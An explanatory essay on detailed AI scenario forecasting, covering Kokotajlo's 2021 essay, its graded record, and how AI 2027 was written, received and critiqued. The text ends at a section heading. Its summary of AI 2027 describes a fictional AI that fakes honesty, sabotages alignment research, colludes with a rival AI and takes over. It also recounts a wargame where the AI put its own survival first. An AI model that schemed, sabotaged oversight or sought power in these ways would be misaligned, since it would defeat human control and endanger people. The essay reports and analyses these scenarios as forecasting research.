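# Detailed scenario forecasting of AI: the case for it, from "What 2026 Looks Like" to AI 2027

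## The 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" and how its predictions turned out

A scenario forecast of AI is a dated, step-by-step story of the future that gives its authors' best guess at one plausible path. Most forecasters instead make probability forecasts, which state the chance that a defined event will happen by a given date, such as a 30% chance that some court grants an AI legal personhood before 2030. Once a few hundred of these forecasts have come due, anyone can check whether the events a forecaster rated at 30% happened about 30% of the time. A scenario can't be scored this way, and a long one is nearly certain to be wrong somewhere. Scenario writers still think the exercise is worthwhile, because filling in every step exposes gaps and disagreements that a bare percentage hides.

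Daniel Kokotajlo has done more than anyone to make the case for detailed scenario forecasting of AI. He left a doctorate in philosophy to work at AI Impacts, a research group, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk and then at OpenAI, according to the blog of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he now directs. TIME's 2024 profile *Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that he resigned from OpenAI after two years and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, with about $2 million in equity at stake. His organisation is best known for AI 2027, a long scenario published in April 2025. He had tried the method once before, alone, in Kokotajlo (2021), *What 2026 looks like*, an essay published on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

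Planners had been writing stories about the future for decades before Kokotajlo used one to give his best guess of what would happen. Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, began in the late 1940s with brief stories of how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to an article in *strategy+business*. In 1967 he led an exercise that *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the method, identifies as the origin of scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Unlike Kokotajlo, Shell's planners wanted several plausible stories side by side and did not assign them probabilities. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) write in *Living in the Futures* that sets of three tempted managers to take the middle one as a best guess.

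### Writing forwards, a year at a time

The essay came out of a two-day online workshop that Kokotajlo ran with Katja Grace in June 2021. Participants wrote "vignettes", short histories of the future, and then criticized each other's. In the announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (2021), Kokotajlo gave examples of the objections he hoped for, such as asking whether the US government wouldn't do something at that point, or why and how twenty nations would promise one another not to build a certain kind of AI. Participants then revised their stories and repeated the process. AI Impacts's rule, in its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), was to continue until the complaints about realism subsided.

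His method was to write a history of 2022, take it as given, write the 2023 that would most plausibly follow, and continue year by year until the story reached extinction, utopia or something on that scale. Each year's guess therefore depends on all the earlier ones, and an early mistake carries into everything later. His standard was that he knew of no equally detailed trajectory that seemed clearly more plausible to him. When a step looked doubtful but he could think of nothing better, he kept it. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, and he challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce a story of their own, written in 2021, that was as detailed and more accurate.

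In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo's first reason for writing a detailed scenario was that the writer learns from it. Writing down a concrete example can show that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed. He later said that this can expose plot holes. Some futures that sound crazy turn out to consist of steps that each make sense, while others stop making sense as soon as someone tries to write them out.

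He also thought that most authors write backwards, arranging events to reach an ending they already know, whereas real events follow from what came before. An author who writes forwards can't change 2023 to get the 2026 they want. This is a real constraint, but a weaker one than it sounds. In a note added below the essay soon after ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo explained that he had based the story on a set of underlying trends, that his median date for advanced AI (the date by which it is as likely as not to have arrived) was then around 2029, and that these trends pointed to a dramatic end. Somebody who started from slower trends and wrote forwards just as honestly would have reached a different ending.

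Another reason to write a scenario was that researchers were arguing about the future in phrases such as "fast takeoff", takeoff being the period in which AI goes from automating its own research to far surpassing humans. Two people can agree or disagree about such a phrase without knowing whether they are picturing the same events. If each of them writes a story, the other can point to the month where it stops being believable. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, had written some "tales of doom" that people found helpful, but they lacked dates, durations and numbers. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, had asked for a trajectory with a figure for world GDP in every year, and admitted that he could not write a consistent one himself except for an absurdly fast takeoff.

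In a 2026 interview, Kokotajlo said that ordinary forecasting is great and everybody should do it, and that scenarios complement it (Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). One forecasting tournament gives some reason to want a complement. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the report on the tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) argued for months about the chance that AI causes human extinction. They had incentives to persuade each other and exchanged thousands of forecasts and millions of words, but they did not converge. The tournament does not show whether exchanging scenarios would have changed their minds.

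### Five years in outline

The scenario begins in 2022, when GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is finally obsolete. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models about the size of GPT-3, trained on images and video as well as text. The companies turn them into chatbots that are fun but erratic. Intellectuals consider the chatbots shallow, but people pay for them. Programmers begin to build what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies, which are programs that call a model many times, give each call one small task and combine the results. The goal is an assistant that can carry out an order such as "Buy me a USB stick", but no such assistant exists yet.

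In the essay's 2023, the biggest models have about half a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Training one takes a year and hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue covers the cost within another year or so. Investors put a lot of money into apps that mostly don't work yet. Almost half of the people who worry about AI risk now expect some point of no return by 2030.

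2024 is a lull. Companies refine the models they have, and the largest training run uses something like 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The growth of chatbots slows. New factories ease the chip shortage, and the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. Some systems write notes to themselves as they work, but they lose the thread and drift into gibberish. Propaganda is where AI makes itself felt: Russia, political campaigns and the social media platforms all use it to push opinion around. (Kokotajlo also took "Harris' election" for granted, in passing.)

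In the essay's 2025 chapter, AIs play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts do. Developers achieve this by placing a language model inside a larger system and training the whole system by trial and error. They no longer care about making models bigger and instead let them run longer before answering. Safety researchers set traps to see whether an AI will act treacherously. Sometimes it does, but the results convince nobody, because people can contrive a setting in which the same AI will say almost anything. Training that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 now costs ten million, since it needs a tenth of the computing and computing costs a tenth as much. In the earlier chapters, the biggest model of 2023 has half a trillion parameters and 2024 brings nothing substantially bigger. The 2025 chapter's models already have trillions, perhaps because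 the chapters count parameters differently.

In the essay's version of 2026, AI assistants work and hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots. The stock market goes wild and chips run short again, but world economic growth is no faster than before. The internet has split into four territories, under the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, each with its own automated censorship and propaganda. The essay ends with a long passage on what chatbots say about their own feelings.

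### Spicer's grading

In February 2025, Jonny Spicer graded every claim in the chapters for 2022 to 2024 that he could reasonably treat as a prediction (Spicer 2025, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*). He used two scales that the research group Arb had devised for judging futurists. Correctness runs from 0 (unambiguously wrong) through 1 (ambiguous, or a near miss) to 2 (unambiguously right). Difficulty runs from 1 (already generally known) through 3 (speculative but on trend) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it).

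| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly correct | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column adds up the three years. In his own totals, Spicer put 8 and 6 where the correct sums are 9 and 7. His average correctness of 1.43 is also slightly too high, because 19 twos and 9 ones make 47 points, or 1.34 for each of the 35 predictions.

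More than half of the predictions were fully right, which is a good result for a story whose author expected it to fail quickly. The share falls from 78% in the first year to 50% in the second and 44% in the third, as one would expect when each year builds on the last. Every prediction that Spicer marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so none of the easy ones failed. Spicer listed the claim that revenue would cover training costs and the figure for the largest training run among the most impressive hits. A commenter compared the latter with xAI's Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The worst misses were the predictions that hype would fade as chatbot growth slowed and that the chip shortage would ease. Spicer counted seven new chip factories between 2022 and 2024, of which three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI and none could make the most advanced ones.

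These numbers support only a rough picture. Spicer did the grading himself in about an hour, mostly by intuition, with a few quick searches. He revised several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who did not check every item and was working with Kokotajlo on AI 2027 at the time. Some items, such as "The hype is building" (one of the nine predictions for 2022), are so vague that it is hard to say what would have refuted them. The list of predictions also depended on judgement. When Spicer used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract predictions from the same text, it found two that he had missed.

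One example shows how subjective the scores are. Spicer ranked the prediction that models would not get substantially bigger in 2024 among the essay's three best. Collier listed it as a miss when she went through the essay with Kokotajlo a year later, and he did not argue. She said companies had turned towards efficiency but had also trained some bigger models.

There is also little to compare the result with. Spicer mentioned Isaac Asimov, whose predictions averaged 0.82 for correctness on Arb's scales, but called the comparison unfair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. A better comparison would be another detailed scenario from 2021 by somebody equally well informed. Kokotajlo has recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic found his essay about right when it came out, so part of what looks like foresight may have been common knowledge in a small circle. The blogger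 Scott Alexander, who had joined the team that wrote the sequel, was more impressed. In Alexander (2025), *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote that a reader who missed the date could take the essay for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the past four years.

### Kokotajlo's own review

Kokotajlo reviewed his predictions in an interview with Collier in 2026, the last year the essay covers. He was pleased to have predicted that AI assistants would arrive that year, as they did. The essay's "notes to self" are what the industry now calls chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. Its bureaucracies are close to today's agent frameworks, in which one AI calls another and a third checks the work. The essay also predicted the struggle over chips, though the United States restricted exports to China in late 2022 and the essay had placed this in 2024. Kokotajlo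 says he started with existing technology, asked what the obvious next step would be, and repeated the question. He credits luck for the years he got exactly right.

Predicting text, generating text, reasoning in text and acting as an agent form a sequence, and he got the order right and the timing roughly right. That is better evidence for the method than the tally of 19 out of 35, because a forecaster who made 35 separate guesses about the same years could have scored as well without seeing how one development would lead to the next.

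Kokotajlo was also wrong about how assistants would develop. He expected them to grow out of game-playing AI, with Diplomacy as the breakthrough of 2025. A Diplomacy AI called Cicero appeared in 2022 but did not lead to such assistants, and the companies instead trained their agents on mathematics, programming and web research. He also wrongly predicted that assistants would become companions for video games. Processing the images in real time is expensive and would bring in little revenue, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business side. Writing out a scenario should help the forecaster catch implausible steps like this one, but he missed it.

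New chip factories took longer than Kokotajlo had allowed for. His largest miss was predicting powerful AI propaganda and, as a result, separate internets. In the story, American religious conservatives build their own email service, social network and payment system. In reality, Musk bought Twitter, Donald Trump founded Truth Social, and plenty of left-wing users stayed where they were. Kokotajlo thinks he extrapolated from 2021, when technology companies leaned left and moderated accordingly, and that the companies then lost interest or changed sides. He said AI propaganda might be as powerful as he predicted without anyone having noticed, but conceded that he was probably just wrong.

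He overestimated the pace of AI in some places and underestimated it in others. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, he admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were. But his story had only hundreds of millions of chatbot users by 2026, when by his estimate there were billions. His predictions about technology were more accurate than his predictions about society, and Spicer had the same impression from the first three years. This is a weakness for any scenario whose outcome depends on what governments and voters do.

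### Did the story bring out the cruxes?

A crux is a disputed point that, if settled, would change someone's conclusion. Kokotajlo argues for writing scenarios largely because he hopes they will reveal cruxes. The 2021 essay provides one episode that supports this hope and one that counts against it.

The favourable example is the closing passage, which he titled "chatbot class consciousness", a nod to Marx. By then the story had hundreds of millions of people chatting with AIs, and users would ask about the AIs' feelings millions of times a day, so he had to decide what the AIs would answer. He expected companies to train them to be consistent and avoid scandal, but he thought people would be bored by the easy answer, that a neural network has no feelings. He therefore guessed that competition for users would push chatbots towards more interesting answers, about what pains them and what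 they want. This was partly right. Companies did begin with flat denials and did not all stick to them, but by 2026 he thought he had put too much weight on the market, and Collier observed that Anthropic and xAI seemed to have shaped their chatbots' characters out of conviction. He told her that he only thought to ask the question when he got to that part of the story. We have only his word for this, but it supports the method, because forecasters can assign a probability only to a question that somebody has already framed, and writing the scenario led him to frame this one.

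In the note below the essay, Kokotajlo reported his impression that many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than 20 years off had read the story and found it about right, without realising where it was heading. In his unfinished draft of the next chapter, AIs take over the world in 2027, and a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, follows by 2029 at the latest. He had stopped at 2026 because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write, and he wanted the earlier part online so that comments could help him with it. He never finished the chapter. OpenAI hired him the following year, and Alexander writes that Kokotajlo was limited in what he could publicly speculate about while he worked there.

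Readers with very different expectations could agree with all five years of the story, despite its detail, without discovering that they disagreed with Kokotajlo. The main disagreement was over what the AIs of 2026 would make possible in 2027, and he had not published that part. In the note, he tried to fix this by asking which of the abilities an AI would need to speed up AI research or seize power were missing, even in a weak form, from the story's 2026. He also stated the ending in a few plain sentences, which drew immediate objections. One commenter gave a 99.9999% chance that there would be no Dyson swarm, an immense array of solar collectors around the sun, within eight years, and expected human-level AI in the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo asked for disagreements about events up to 2026, but got a long argument about whether the machinery for taking apart the planet Mercury would melt.

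*Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* (Lifland and Griffin, 2024) describes a better remedy. Workshop participants wrote scenarios in five stages, running from the present to superintelligence, and then discussed them in groups of three. For each scenario, they gave the median date they would expect for superintelligence if that scenario had come true up to a given stage. This exercise needs both a scenario to set the condition and a probability forecast to answer the question. A reader of the 2021 essay who accepted everything through 2026 and still answered "2045" would have found the disagreement quickly.

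## How AI 2027 was written and what it predicted

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety research podcast, Eli Lifland recalled writing the first draft of what became AI 2027 in early 2024, with a little help from Kokotajlo. Lifland ranks first among forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, joined them around mid-2024. The three worked full time until they published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, worked part-time, mostly on chips and security.

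Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote the story forwards, one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021. When they reached an ending, they threw the story away and began again. *AI 2027* mentions one restart, but the edition laid out as a book (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) says they started over many times. Restarting let them repair early mistakes, which Kokotajlo could not easily do in 2021. It also weakened the discipline of writing forwards, because they had already written one ending and knew where the next attempt might lead. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, but outsiders can't verify this.

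They finished the "race" ending first, in which AI kills nearly everyone, then went back to the same turning point and wrote a "slowdown" branch in which humans stay in control. Lifland told AXRP that they did this mainly to work out what success would look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem surer than they were. The slowdown branch was harder to write. They tried for a while to write a version in which aligning the AI (getting it to have the goals its developers intend) required a pause of more than two or three months, but they could not make the geopolitics believable, so in the published branch a few months are enough. Trying to write a good outcome thus showed them that it depended on the luck of alignment taking only a few months, which is a better argument for scenario writing than most of the general arguments for it.

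More than 100 people commented on drafts, among them Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about language models. Scott Alexander volunteered from October 2024 and rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks his rewriting probably contributed a lot to the scenario's success, so the scenario's wide readership is poor evidence that readers found the forecasting sound.

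### What the research supplements contributed

The authors published five research supplements alongside the story and worked on both in parallel. Dean's compute forecast, about how many AI chips there would be and who would have them, came early, and the team put its numbers straight into the story. The supplement on AI goals began as a list of hypotheses about what an advanced AI would want. The authors used the one they thought most likely, that AIs come to value things like power and knowledge for their own sake, though Lifland recalls giving it only a 10% or 20% chance. The security forecast mostly confirmed their belief that China could steal a leading model.

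The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. For timelines, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used time horizon measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On coding tasks, time horizons had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. Lifland and Jurkovic extended the trend and added time for the gaps between METR's tasks and real work. For takeoff, the authors estimated how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortened that time to account for the speed-up they expected from AI. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue.

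Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but that these two supplements otherwise mainly explained the authors' reasoning. The year came from Kokotajlo. When drafting began, 2027 was his median estimate for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can). He thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly had to train it on those. A fault in the timelines model therefore does not by itself refute the date, and the model is not independent support for it either, because the authors had already chosen the date.

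### The tabletop exercise

The team also explored possible futures through a tabletop exercise, a simulation in which participants play companies, governments or AIs and decide what happens next. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, a game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It starts at the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. China has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and is running its own copy. In the published story China gets only the previous model, so the race is even closer in the game.

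The game starts there because the authors consider April 2027 the last point in their story that is close to a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to intervene much before somebody automates research engineering, and that no company's security is likely to keep China out. After that point, governments will consider extreme moves, and the authors want to see which ones. Most games end with superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Sometimes the governments are inattentive and the leading company ends up in charge. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and in a few games the players start a third world war.

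The project's own pages give different counts of these games. AI 2027 cites about 25 exercises that informed the scenario. The "About Us" page credits more than a dozen in its list of contributions, but further down it says the team has run over 30. The last figure may include games run too late to affect the text.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler described playing the AI in an exercise with about a dozen people. Other players took the roles of US president and chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI grew more capable at the pace set by AI 2027. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and under the values he rolled, he had to put its survival ahead of humanity's good whenever the two conflicted. He pointed out that a real superintelligence would make better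 plans than he could.

The speed of progress is an input to the game, and dice decide whether the AI is dangerous, so no number of games can show whether takeoff will be fast or whether AI will be misaligned. The game can show what informed people do when they have to act as a frightened president with half an hour to decide, and it may turn up moves that the authors had missed. But this evidence isn't independent of the scenario, because the players start from the authors' assumptions and the authors then use what the players do.

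Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from facilitators' experience of running a separate game, Intelligence Rising, over 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. They found that races between developers were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that corporate and national interests were hard to reconcile. A pattern that recurs in dozens of games with different players is unlikely to come from one group's personalities, but it could still come from the game's rules. The study reports what facilitators observed and leaves participants' evaluations to later work.

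Neither Adler's account nor this study measures whether playing makes forecasts more accurate. The AI Futures Project reports that its staff and many participants found the exercise helpful, but a game can seem helpful and still make forecasts worse. A proper test would collect probabilities from players before and after a game, do the same with people who only read the briefing, and later check whose forecasts were more accurate.

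### The progress multiplier

Most of the plot of AI 2027 depends on one number, the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. The multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026, meaning the leading company makes as much progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take to run, so an AI that writes code instantly does not produce an enormous multiplier.

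The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which the authors credit with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which continues to grow at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. The multiplier is also relative to the speed of ordinary research. In the authors' example, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 normally halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days until research hit its limits. If ordinary research would hit those limits after five to ten years, the accelerated research would hit them after 18 to 37 days.

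| Date in the story | Model | Multiplier | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-specified coding problems quickly, fails at long tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Nearly matches top experts at running experiments |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Superhuman coder |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Leaves most human researchers with nothing useful to add |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Better than any human at AI research |

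### From mid-2025 to the vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito but often get it wrong. By the end of the year OpenBrain is building data centres that can train a model with 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. The authors call this a thousand times what GPT-4 needed, but their own figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵, makes it 500 times. In 2026 OpenBrain earns $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing. The stock market rises 30%, junior programmers struggle to find work, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, begins to nationalise its AI research.

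Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, copying it in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies of it. Together they equal 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, however, because research involves more than coding. In July the company releases a cheaper version to the public and announces that it has achieved AGI. By August its multiplier is 25 and China's is 10.

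Agent-4 then turns out to have goals of its own. Its training rewarded success on difficult tasks, and the trainers could check its honesty only in narrow areas, so it learned to succeed and to look honest. Agent-3, which tests it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been spending effort on sabotage. The human alignment researchers learn of this and circulate a memo about their concerns, which somebody leaks to the *New York Times* in October. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

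In the AI 2027 race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins the trust of officials by being extremely useful to them. By the end of 2028, AI-directed factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that puts a single successor, Consensus-1, in charge on both sides. The treaty is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people have become an obstacle to its expansion.

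The AI 2027 slowdown ending starts with a 6–4 vote to slow down instead of racing ahead. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, brings in outside experts, catches the copies contradicting one another and shuts them down. It then builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English and speeds up AI research by a factor of only 20. To make up for the delay, the president gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. An aligned successor follows in January 2028 and superintelligence in April, only four months later than in the race ending. The superintelligence is safe, though its makers are not certain of this. China's AI is misaligned and betrays its own government in a secret deal. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee that controls the American AI ever gives up its power, and states that this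 path is not a recommendation.

AI 2027 is much more confident in its early chapters than in its later ones. Through 2026 it relies heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and it gives figures that anyone could check. For example, it predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025. In the 2027 chapters, AI begins to speed up its own development, and progress outpaces the earlier trends. Within one year, the scenario goes from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that surpasses all humans at everything. AI 2027 gives this pace as roughly a median guess but considers it plausible that events would move up to about five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

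That range affects the plot as well as the dates. The committee finds it hard to stop because DeepCent is two months behind and two months amounts to years of research. If that year of progress took five years, a two-month lead would matter far less, and there would be time for an election and a treaty before the decisive vote. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real events were moving about 70–90% as fast as those in the story.

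### Why 2027

The year in *AI 2027*'s title was the single most likely year (the mode) in its authors' forecasts for superhuman AI, but most of their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians for AGI. Kokotajlo's was 2027 when drafting began and moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's was 2038 in January 2024, while he was drafting the scenario, and had fallen to 2031 by publication.

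The team considered moving the story back by a year but decided against it because rewriting would have taken a lot of time and, in Kokotajlo's view, would not have changed the implications. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that changing it "would be annoying". He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four-fifths of possible futures would be slower.

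Mode and median can differ because a forecast of this kind is lopsided. AGI can't arrive before today, but it can arrive decades late. To take an illustrative case, which is not the authors' own model, suppose the waiting time from April 2025 follows a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve) with a median of 3 years and a spread, σ, of 0.6. The mode of a lognormal is the median multiplied by e^(−σ²):

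3 × e^(−0.36) ≈ 2.1 years

In this example, AGI is most likely to arrive around May 2027, while the median is April 2028. The most likely calendar year is 2027, at about 26% against 20% for 2028, but there is still a 56% chance that AGI arrives after 2027. A forecaster can therefore put 2027 in a title as the most likely year and still think AGI will probably arrive later.

The AI Futures Project's post on early reactions to *AI 2027* gives a more concrete reason for the gap. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and any of them could delay AI. A scenario written this way is too smooth, and it also moves too fast if most of the omitted surprises would cause delays.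 Lifland made a similar point to AXRP about events with a 3% chance each month. A writer would leave them out every month, even though at least one is about 84% likely within five years. He thinks the team should probably have included more such surprises.

### Paying people to disagree

The authors wanted readers to identify where the story went wrong, so the AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error in its work and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also offered at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on a forecast important enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario. They invited public bets as well. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, and Jan Kulveit bet on how accurate the whole scenario would be.

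Most of the other offers were bets on whether AI would begin improving itself explosively in 2027 or 2028. The team could make that bet only so many times, and it did not test the rest of the scenario. They therefore asked for conditional bets on what would happen *if* the explosion came on schedule. Someone who considers the date absurd can still bet on whether, in that case, China would steal the weights or a committee would vote to slow down.

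## How AI 2027 was received, and the charges of false precision and anchoring

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's post on reactions to AI 2027, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The best-documented reader in government is JD Vance, the US vice president. 80,000 Hours mentions him in its introduction to the podcast episode *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, and he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it, in an interview dated 21 May 2025 (Metacast, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*).

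Experts disagreed about it from the start. Yoshua Bengio recommended it highly, though his endorsement on the AI 2027 website praised this type of exercise for raising important questions and added that nobody has a crystal ball. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the *New York Times* that the forecast did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence". The columnist who interviewed him, in a piece reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), doubted that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills they needed, but thought that this kind of forecasting was worth doing. Gary Marcus later said he had read only a little piece of the draft he commented on. (The team had sent him all of it.)

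The more useful critics challenged a particular step in the scenario. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the story gives one AI the power to kill everyone while leaving everybody else's defences close to where they are today, despite huge advances in medicine and manufacturing. Inference Magazine's review of AI 2027 agreed that very good coding agents were coming soon, but the reviewer thought a superhuman coder would speed up research by a factor of between 1.2 and 3, rather than the 5 that AI 2027 estimated. The reviewer argued that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, so researchers who can code instantly will still have to wait for results. The reviewer would rather have a lab with 6 million chips and 33,000 automated coders than one with 5 million chips and 200,000 coders.

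AI 2027 estimated that humans alone would need about a hundred years to get to superintelligence, and that AI would compress this into roughly one. Steve Newman raised a related objection: nearly every part of the research process would have to speed up enormously, and a single slow part would prevent such a speedup. In its post, the team endorsed a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that an AI better than the best humans at every research task leaves no slow human tasks behind. Greenblatt granted that a shortage of computing power could still be very important. Comparing how much good and average researchers achieve with the same chips could partly settle this disagreement.

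### The timelines model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed attack on the scenario's numbers. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined only the timelines supplement. One of the supplement's two methods extended the time horizon trend to the level of a superhuman coder. Lifland put that level at tasks that take a person 10 years, while Jurkovic put it at six weeks.

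The trouble starts with how fast the horizon grows. In one version of the model, to which Lifland gave 45% weight, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the next take 0.9T, 0.81T and so on, and the total for infinitely many doublings is finite:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

The model's central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. The calculations below show the effect of this. They assume 167 working hours in a month and leave out any speed-up from AI helping with research.

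| Growth in time horizon | Doublings | If each takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 6 weeks | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic's thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but with shrinking doubling times this changes the forecast arrival date by only eight months. Peter Johnson, another critic, put a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds into the authors' simulation. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

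*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) gives a fair answer to the nanosecond example. It argues that how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who starts with a much weaker AI should also start with a much longer doubling time. It also defends faster-than-exponential growth in general, on the grounds that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and doubling at a steady pace can't take the horizon from 15 minutes to infinity in a finite time.

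But this argument does not establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and the date depends heavily on both. If each doubling took 8% less time than the last, the limit would be 56 months, and at 15% it would be 30. The original model fixed the figure at 10% in every accelerating run. Lifland conceded in his first reply that the choice of function was "fairly arbitrary". titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to the same measurements, with three adjustable numbers each, and could hardly tell the fits apart. By 2030, one curve reached infinity and the other reached a few months. Six more curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust, put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from within a year to never. AI 2027's authors said they liked this part and that it would have suited their own blog.

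titotal also found plain mistakes. The model assumed that AI's contribution to research would grow smoothly from a multiplier of 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Run backwards, the code gave about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed (0.1 rising to 7.5) and had interpolated the whole multiplier by mistake. Halfway along, the code therefore had AI making research 3.06 times as fast, when he had intended 1.87. Fixing this alone delayed the median by nine months. With the other corrections that titotal and Johnson prompted, and a few of the team's own, Lifland's median under this method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

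The second method, which the authors preferred, began by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. titotal found that the simulation code did not contain this curve and instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland replied that the fit had informed those dates. The team later agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and blamed time pressure for leaving it in.

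### The wrong curve, and what the model was for

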